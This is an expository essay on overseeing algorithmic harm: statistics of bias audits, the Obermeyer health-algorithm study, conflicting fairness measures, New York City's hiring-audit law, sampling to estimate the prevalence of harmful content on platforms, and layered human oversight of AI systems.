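The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If a fair tool selected people at a rate of 30%, and 100 women and 100 men applied, one sex's selection rate would fall below 80% of the other's about 30% of the time. In very large samples, the rule can miss a real difference. With 20,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 30% and 29%, *z* is about 2.2, yet the ratio is 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold. An auditor needs both the ratio, which measures the size of a gap, and the significance test, which measures how easily chance could explain it.

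She can also work out in advance how many people she needs. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80%, the number of people in each group must be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80%. For true rates of 30% and 24%, *n* is about 855. With 100 people in each group, the power is only about 16%, so the audit would miss the gap roughly five times in six. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that a tool is fair.

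This is a serious problem for small groups, especially those defined by two traits at once. Suppose 40 of the applicants are women from an ethnic minority, and the auditor compares them with 960 men from the majority. If the true rates are again 24% and 30%, the auditor has about a 14% chance of detecting the difference. Adding more men would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 women. The test would flag a problem only if the tool selected six or fewer of them, which is at most half the men's rate.

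Testing many groups also raises the number of false alarms. US employers report their workers by seven categories of race and ethnicity and two sexes, which combine to make 14 groups. An auditor who compares 13 of them with the remaining one would have almost a 50% chance of at least one false alarm from a fair tool, if the tests were independent. She can demand stronger evidence from each test, but then she needs data on even more people. Pooling records from several years or employers gives her larger groups, but the result may not describe any particular employer's use of the tool.

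### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

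The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

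Although the tool didn't use race as an input, its developer had introduced bias by training it to predict health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

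The tool was nearly unbiased in predicting costs. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would probably have approved the tool.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new versions that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no tool can know in advance.

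The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors could correct the tool one patient at a time, but they made little difference. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference may be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors also had to consider other things, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home, so these figures don't test their judgement alone. But the result fits the proposed match, because comparing thousands of patients exposed a bias that individual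 review had barely reduced.

The researchers also had much better access than most auditors. They could see the tool's inputs, scores and target, and what later happened to the patients.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether equal scores meant equal need, which is only one standard of fairness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes several others and explains why a tool usually can't meet all of them.

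Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. In both groups, the bank's tool approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| Standard | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Approval rate among people who would repay, and among those who wouldn't | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
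| Calibration | Share of approved applicants who repay (and of refused applicants who wouldn't) | 48 of 56, or 86% | 32 of 44, or 73% | No |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 44% | No |

The impact ratio for group B is 0.79, so the tool also fails the four-fifths rule, although it treats people with the same prospects alike. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to approve group B's applicants more often than group A's applicants with the same prospects.

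Better predictions would solve only part of the problem. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that equalised odds and calibration can both hold only in special cases, such as when a tool makes no errors or the groups repay at the same rate. But a tool that made no errors would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an even lower impact ratio of 0.67.

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds and accused its developer, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. Both findings could be true, so more data couldn't have settled the dispute.

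An auditor can report several measures, but it is safer to decide which one matters before seeing the results, because an employer who chooses afterwards may pick one that its tool passes.

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

Equalised odds and calibration both require knowing people's actual outcomes. The hospital recorded its patients' health whether or not they entered the programme, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compare approval rates for men and women, but it can't calculate what share of creditworthy women it turned away.

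The repayment records of approved customers only hint at whether the bank holds women to a higher standard than men. Suppose 95% of the women it approves repay their loans, compared with 90% of the men. The bank may be stricter with women, or it may use the same cut-off for everyone and have more very safe borrowers among the women. To find out, the bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its tool would refuse and see how many repay, at the cost of some bad loans. An employer would find this harder, because hiring someone at random costs much more than making a small loan.

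Even known outcomes may reflect unfair decisions. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are more likely to decide wrongly that members of a minority have violated their parole. A tool that reproduced those decisions perfectly would meet equalised odds and calibration, because both are tested against the recorded violations, which are assumed to be correct.

### Delay and the need for a remedy

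Audits of live decisions take time. If the employer in the first example receives 100 applications a month from each sex, it needs about eight and a half months to reach 855 in each group. By then, about 51 women will have missed out on an interview because of the tool. Running the tool on old applications before launch could reveal the gap sooner, but it wouldn't show how recruiters will respond to the tool's recommendations.

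Finding the gap doesn't give those women their interviews either. A rejected applicant could appeal to a person and add evidence the tool never had. This is a good way to correct a plain mistake, such as a misread qualification. It is less useful against a small bias spread over many decisions, because the person hearing the appeal sees only one file. Applicants also have to know that a tool rejected them, and those who don't appeal get nothing.

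An audit can make up for some of these weaknesses. Once the auditor has found the cause, the employer can run the corrected tool on past applications and contact the people who now pass, without waiting for them to complain. The hospital could do the same and offer a place in the next round of the programme to the patients it finds. If someone else has already taken the job, compensation may be the only remedy.

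### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Employers who violate the law can be fined up to $1,500 a day.

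The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. It relies on publicity, the risk of lawsuits under other laws, and applicants who avoid biased employers. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that rejected applicants can't sue under the law, and that employers don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

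Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were looking for a job. In autumn 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then verified what the students found and asked employers for corrections. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and 124 of the 391 had no open job in the city at the time. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Two employers could therefore use the same software differently, and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders usually can't check. Wright and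 colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private, since a low ratio can be used against them in court. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of the market as a whole.

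Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and it is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit that compared only women with men would have missed them.

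Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the first example, with its 1,000 men and 1,000 women, also included 300 applicants of unknown sex. If all 300 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 240 out of 1,300 and the impact ratio 0.62. If all 300 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.38. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this figure depends on an extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, it would be 28%.

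The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but it often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule.

Some audits had little connection to the employer's own decisions. Employers may pool their data with that of other companies, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. In one case, they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about the tool. Some of the 2024 audits also appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so a yearly audit may not examine new data.

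The city has done little to catch such faults. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

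Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, cited limited resources, and declined to look for violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

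Waiting for complaints is a particularly poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected applicant sees only her own case. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), by contrast, plans to rescind its guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule. In July 2026, its agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has since gone to the White House for review. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios without the guidelines, but a low ratio might worry employers less.

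A second federal proposal could do more damage to the audits. According to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, the EEOC also voted in July 2026 to propose ending the reports on race and sex that private employers with 100 or more workers have filed for decades, and the related recordkeeping duty. New York's audits use the categories from those reports. If employers stop asking people for this information, the audits will be missing even more of it.

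## When is checking a sample enough to oversee harmful content?

A hiring audit needs only a few facts about each applicant, and a computer can count them. To judge whether a post or a chatbot's answer is harmful, someone has to look at it, and there is far too much content to check it all. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Checking 200 billion items in a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take over a million full-time reviewers. Chatbot providers also handle more text than their staff could read, and much of it is private.

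Reviewers who check a sample can start with user reports to find faults, but they need a representative sample to measure prevalence, the share of outputs or views that contain harmful content. People seldom report harmful material that they went looking for. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that prevalence on the image-sharing platform Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

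### How to draw the sample

The simplest method is to draw items at random, each with the same chance. Suppose a moderator draws 10,000 items and finds 10 harmful ones. Her estimate *p* is 0.1%, and with *n* items in the sample the 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

or roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. (The formula is a little crude for so few finds. An exact calculation gives about 0.05% to 0.18%.) To halve the width of the range, she has to label four times as many items.

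A reviewer who finds nothing harmful in a sample can still set an upper limit on the rate of harmful items. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after checking 30,000 items and finding none harmful, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. On a platform with a billion items a day, a rate at that limit would still mean 100,000 harmful items a day.

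Large platforms usually sample views instead of items, because content does its harm by being seen. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post that people see a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post that one person sees. Prevalence is then

Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ,

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views of item *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. A thousand harmful videos that nobody watches add nothing to this figure, while one that goes viral can raise it noticeably. For a chatbot, weighting by views changes little, since usually only one person reads each answer. The measure also counts a view by a teenager in crisis the same as a view by an adult who scrolls past.

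Reviewers can learn more from the same number of labels if they sample more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose a classifier, a program that scores content for signs of harm, marks 10,000 of a million views as suspicious. Of the suspicious views, 800 are harmful, as are 200 of the other 990,000, so the overall prevalence is 0.1%. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 10 harmful ones. If reviewers instead draw 1,000 of the suspicious views and 9,000 of the rest, they can expect to find about 80 harmful views in the first group and 2 in the second.

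The raw share, 82 in 10,000, is about eight times too high. To correct it, the reviewers weight each harmful view they find by the number of views it represents, which is 10 for a suspicious view and 110 for any other. The estimate is then 80 × 10 + 2 × 110 = 1,020 harmful views in a million, or about 0.1%. The 95% range shrinks from about ±0.06 to ±0.03 percentage points.

Pinterest samples each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its classifier score. Dobi and colleagues found that this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. In a simulation, a much worse classifier made the estimate's uncertainty range 63% wider but left the estimate almost unbiased. Giving the score too much weight makes the estimate less precise, because a harmful item that the classifier overlooks then rarely enters the sample, and when it does, it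 represents a huge number of views. Raising the score to the fourth power made the uncertainty range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

### Harms too rare or too urgent to sample

If one in a million of a chatbot's replies is harmful in a certain way, a random sample of 10,000 replies contains 0.01 cases on average. The provider would have to label about 3 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, yet at a billion replies a day, users would receive about a thousand such replies daily. Sampling suspicious replies more heavily helps only if the classifier used to find them can recognise the harm, and in that case the provider can run the classifier on every reply and act on what it flags.

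Child abuse imagery is the clearest example of content for which checking a sample is not enough. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent over 2 million reports of shared or re-shared photos and videos of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. If each report covered one item and there were 200 billion items in total, about one item in 100,000 would be reported. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of these items on average, and even a perfect estimate of the rate would not help the children in the pictures.

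Automatic blocking works well for known images. YouTube stores hashes, or digital fingerprints, of material that breaks its rules and uses them to stop people from uploading it again. Hashes can't identify new images, so a classifier or a person has to identify those.

When only one reply in a million is harmful, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. If it catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, then out of a billion replies it will flag 950 harmful ones and about a million harmless ones. People can't review a million flags a day, so most flags need an automatic response that does little damage when it is wrong, and reviewers should see only the most alarming cases.

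Conversations with suicidal users are common enough to appear in a random sample. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to its chatbot contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. Reviewers could use larger samples to track how common such messages are. But the person needs help during the conversation, and a review a week later is too late. Blocking the user's messages may cut off someone who is asking for help, so it makes more sense to block answers that describe methods of suicide and continue the conversation.

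The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. If so, the systems detected the risk, but the escalation was missing. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls, under which a small team reviews signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account and can alert the parents. That December, Anthropic described a more automatic approach, in which a classifier detects possible suicide risk in a conversation with its chatbot Claude and displays a banner with sources of help. A banner does little harm when the alarm is false, but the user has to take the next step.

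### Who labels the sample

A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. If labellers have a catch rate *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then a true prevalence θ will appear as

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues work through a case in which the true prevalence θ and the false-positive rate *f* are both 0.1%, and the true-positive rate *r* is 90%. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure, and about half of the items flagged as violations are harmless. A platform that knows *r* and *f* can calculate the true prevalence by subtracting *f* from the measured figure and dividing by *r* − *f*. However, it has to recheck thousands of harmless items to estimate an *f* this small.

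Outsiders can also use the formula as a rough check on false alarms. False alarms alone can't exceed the measured prevalence, so if a platform reports 0.08%, its labellers must be wrongly marking fewer than about one harmless view in 1,200. The reported figure doesn't put a similar limit on misses. If labellers overlook half of all violations, the figure will be roughly half what it should be, and outsiders can't detect the error from the figure alone.

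Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes how at least two people label each view in its prevalence samples, and a third breaks ties. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which covers a related measure, also mentions a tiebreaker but does not report how often one is needed. YouTube's own teams judge its sampled videos, and YouTube acknowledges that its 95% range does not account for the quality of their ratings.

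Pinterest's tests give some idea of how much labellers differ. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviewers and a majority vote of three against expert labels. In two policy areas, the majority caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 1.9 points fewer of the harmless items. These test sets probably contain many borderline cases, so labellers should disagree less on ordinary posts. They can disagree much more when judging whether an answer was good enough than when judging whether a picture breaks a rule. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

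Platforms now use language models for much of their labelling. Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review, and people check a random sample of its work. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three model runs came close to a single human reviewer. Individual models varied much more, catching from 14 percentage points fewer of the violations than the human did to 8 points more. Switching models could therefore change a platform's measured prevalence of violations even if its content stays the same.

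### What the published figures mean

Meta publishes prevalence by type of harm. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) singles out these changes:

| Harm and platform | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

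If 0.2% of views on Facebook are of violent content that breaks the rules, someone who views 250 posts a day will see such content about every other day. Meta attributes the increase in violent content to world events, and the decrease in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. But it had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, so the new method could account for part of either change.

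The measured prevalence of harmful content can change because human reviewers label samples differently. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and workflows for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples.

YouTube publishes its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos it should have removed. When YouTube (2021) introduced the measure, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier, according to the NZ Herald. The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts but includes recordings of broadcasts. It also depends on YouTube's rules, and YouTube notes that it rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy. YouTube's rate isn't comparable with Meta's figures, because it covers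 nearly all of YouTube's rules together, while each of Meta's figures covers only one kind of violation.

An average can also hide harm that falls on a few people. After Meta loosened its rules in early 2025, it reported that prevalence had "largely remained unchanged" for most problem areas, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Yet Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count in which hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to over 30,000. The lawmakers may have received more comments of every kind, so the count doesn't show whether the rate of hateful comments rose. But 30,000 hateful comments would barely change the prevalence across the whole platform, however much they matter to the people who receive them. Finding such a pattern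 requires a separate sample for the group at risk.

### What outsiders can verify

In 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures on harmful content for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that Meta's controls were suitable and that Meta had calculated the figures by its stated criteria. It gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled the content correctly, although much of the uncertainty comes from the labelling. For some rare harms, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta published only an upper limit on prevalence ("at most 0.05%" on Facebook). It published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation, although it had acted on 19.8 million items on Facebook that quarter.

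Other companies disclose less. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential. YouTube gave a percentage when it launched its rate but withheld the total number of views, which would have been far more alarming. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, argues that this lack of information suits the company. He cites an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that 100 English-language channels with hate speech would earn about $13.3 million from advertising in 2026. The group picked channels it classified as hateful, so its estimate doesn't measure how common such videos are, but it does give regulators particular channels to ask about.

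Outsiders can also draw their own samples. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured misinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and its results were consistent with those of an earlier round. Such sampling is a useful check on whether a platform is getting better or worse. It can't confirm the platforms' own figures, because Science Feedback applies its own definition of misinformation and sees only what the platforms let researchers see.

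### Overseeing the system instead of the post

A platform can use sampling to assess its rules, classifiers and reviewers, but each person whose post it removes wants to know about that post. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that regulators have paid too much attention to individual posts. She criticises the common view that a platform is like a court, applying speech rules to one post after another. This view makes it seem natural to hold a platform accountable by giving every user an individual review after the decision.

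Douek objects that the most important decisions come earlier and affect many posts at once. A platform decides how confident a classifier must be before it removes a post, which languages get trained reviewers, and whether the people who enforce the rules report to the people responsible for its growth. An appeal about one post doesn't change these decisions. She wants regulators to address them directly, for example by requiring platforms to separate enforcement from growth and lobbying, and to publish content moderation plans.

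Mistakes are unavoidable at such volumes, so a platform has to decide which mistakes it would rather make and how many are acceptable, as Douek argued earlier in *Governing Online Speech* (2021). A platform can measure its mistakes by checking a random sample. Meta labels a sample of the posts it has acted on, and in mid-2026 it estimated that about 91% of its actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, which means about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The figures are compatible, but the second makes mistakes seem much rarer because it is a share of everything posted rather than a share of removals.

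Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 support Douek's argument. On Facebook, users appealed against about 800 removals for child sexual exploitation, while Meta restored 180,500 items. For spam, users appealed against 21,600 removals and Meta restored 54.1 million items. Meta may not have offered an appeal in every case, and some of the restored items had been removed in earlier quarters. Even so, Meta must have restored nearly all of these items without an appeal, probably because it found a faulty rule or classifier and reversed all the removals it had caused.

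Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars already understood moderation as a system and that the picture Douek attacks is largely a caricature. This objection challenges Douek's account of the field but does not refute her proposals.

### What an appeal is for

A more serious objection comes from individual rights. Someone whose post is wrongly removed has a legitimate complaint even if 91%, or even 99.9%, of the platform's removals are correct. If the post was a journalist's evidence of a war crime or a candidate's last statement before an election, restoring it after the next quarterly review comes too late. The average may also hide that a classifier makes most of its mistakes on one dialect, which reviewers can detect only by comparing groups.

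The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's moderation decisions. A platform must tell users why it restricted their content. They then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The poster or the reporter can take the dispute to an independent settlement body, though its decisions aren't binding. News media get more protection under a separate EU law. According to a reply published by the European Parliament, very large platforms must give them reasons and 24 hours to respond before restricting their content. This is somewhat like a veto before the harm, but the platform still makes the decision.

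Platforms don't always handle complaints well. KPMG compared the audits that the Act requires and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in 2024/25, particularly the duty to handle complaints. But a negative opinion can mean little. Google (2025) points out that its auditor found it compliant with 94% of its obligations, yet had to give each service a negative opinion overall because a single failure is enough to require one.

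The Act also requires the kind of oversight Douek wants. Very large platforms must annually assess the risks their design creates and take measures against them. They must also publish how often they reversed decisions after complaints and how accurate their automated tools are. Individual rights also have a place in this work. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and its *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* proposes testing such measures against the standards that international human rights law sets for limits on free expression.

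Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because the people who complain aren't typical. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook users appealed about 770,000 of 17.4 million actions for hate speech, and Meta restored 293,000 items. Even if every restoration had followed an appeal, so that 38% of appeals succeeded, we couldn't infer the error rate among the other 16.6 million actions. But a complaint can add evidence that the first decision lacked, such as that a slur was a quotation or a joke between friends.

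## How should a system that causes several kinds of harm be overseen?

Many AI systems cause more than one kind of harm. A tool that checks head scans for bleeding can miss a bleed in one patient, which is accident harm. If it misses bleeds more often in one group of patients, that group gets worse care, which is allocative harm. A chatbot that screens job applicants can rank women too low and also insult one of them. Matching oversight to harm would give the scan tool a veto and an audit, and the chatbot an audit and a sampled review. This does not settle how the people doing these jobs should work together, which matters most when a single fault causes both harms.

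### Three layers

The framework by Gaube and colleagues combines several layers of oversight for a system that causes several kinds of harm. In the real-time layer, a person watches individual outputs and can veto any of them. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and can retrain the system or change how staff use it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts, for example by ordering a hospital to retrain a model after reports from patients.

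People in every layer of oversight monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. For example, a radiologist notices that the scan tool has marked a harmless calcification as a bleed. She judges that the patient could get needless treatment, decides to overrule the tool and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer follows the same steps with a month of false alarms, and the hospital may then stop using the tool for some groups of patients.

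The systemic layer can include both audits and samples. The compliance layer has no counterpart in the matching of oversight forms to kinds of harm. Compliance officers check whether the organisation meets its obligations, and they rely heavily on reports from the other layers.

### A hiring tool in all three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring tool in which one part transcribes applicants' video interviews and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores the applicants. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person, though she may ignore them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score.

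Suppose an applicant with a strong accent records her answers on an old phone, and the transcript is garbled. A warning tool alerts the manager, who sets the score aside, watches the video and judges the answers herself. She then reports the problem to the other two layers of oversight, a technician and a compliance officer. The technician checks on a dashboard whether non-native speakers as a group get lower scores, and can stop the scoring. The compliance officer judges whether the pattern is a fairness problem, suggests a remedy, and can also stop the scoring.

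The manager can reduce an unfair pattern here because its cause can be seen in individual cases, as outdated records could in Allegheny County. But the warning tool can only estimate transcription errors, since nobody has a correct transcript to compare with. If the software mistranscribes an accent but reports high confidence, the manager may get no warning. The scoring part may also have learned to give higher scores to phrases that native speakers use, so even a perfect transcript could lead to an unfair score. This could show up in the technician's comparison of groups, but probably not in a single video.

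The manager also has a reason not to look too closely. Her group leader holds her accountable for filling posts quickly, and every video she watches takes time the tool was meant to save.

### When the patient is the overseer

In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor measures the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background dose that a pump delivers, even while she sleeps. The patient enters her meals and starts the larger doses herself. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

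The real-time overseer is usually the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child. The patient may feel shaky or sweaty even when the sensor reading looks normal. If the overseer doubts a reading, she can check it with a finger-prick blood test, and she can switch to manual control. She also has a stronger interest in getting it right than any hired overseer. The job applicant has no role in overseeing the tool that scores her.

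The patient can't watch the pump while she is asleep, so an alarm has to wake her. Lying on the sensor can produce a falsely low reading, and a patient who gets too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

In the systemic layer, clinicians review her records every quarter, and the manufacturer's engineers look for faults across many patients. They can find problems she might not notice from day to day, such as glucose that is repeatedly high after meals. Gaube and colleagues describe no compliance layer for this case, although medical regulators control these devices.

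All the harm in this example is physical injury, but it calls for two forms of oversight. The patient needs a veto when her glucose drops suddenly, and slow damage to her health requires a review of many readings. So a system that causes only one kind of harm may still need several layers of oversight.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on these two cases, air traffic control and head scans, to see whether it was feasible and useful. They didn't test whether it reduces harm. Co-authors with expertise in each field wrote up the cases, so even the test of usability was fairly easy. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measures that a proper test could use, including how well an AI system performs with and without oversight and how long overseers take to resolve a problem.

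### What the layers tell each other

Reviewers can use an audit to decide where to spend their time. Suppose radiologists use the scan tool on 10,000 scans a year, of which 2,000 come from an old scanner. Bleeds appear on 5% of the scans from every machine. An audit finds that radiologists miss 12% of the bleeds on the old scanner's images (12 bleeds) and 4% on the others (16 bleeds). A senior radiologist has time to reread 2,000 scans. If she picks them at random, they will contain between five and six of the missed bleeds on average. If she rereads the old scanner's images, they will contain 12. If the old scanner serves a poor district, rereading its images also narrows the gap in care between that district and others.

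A single case can also inform an audit. Instagram's automated systems removed a post from Brazil that used pictures of breasts to show cancer symptoms, although Meta's rules allowed such posts. As the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains, Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case. The Board then recommended changes to the whole system. One recommendation, mentioned in Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, was to improve detection of text on images. Another, quoted in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), was that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and learn from the mistakes.

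These recommendations didn't end the problem. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) describes fifteen more posts about breast cancer that the company removed and then reconsidered after the Board pointed them out. A random sample of removals could show whether such mistakes have become rarer, which fifteen selected posts can't.

Reviewing a sample can in turn lead a company to change a threshold. Suppose the hiring chatbot has a filter that scores each reply for rudeness and blocks those above 0.9. A reviewer reads 500 replies that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 and finds that 200 are insulting. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would block three harmless replies in this range for every two insulting ones. That may be acceptable if the applicant gets a neutral standard reply instead. But if the filter more often mistakes replies in one dialect for rude ones, applicants who use that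 dialect will get less help. Someone therefore has to repeat the audit after changing the threshold. Similarly, according to Gaube and colleagues, new air traffic control software often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

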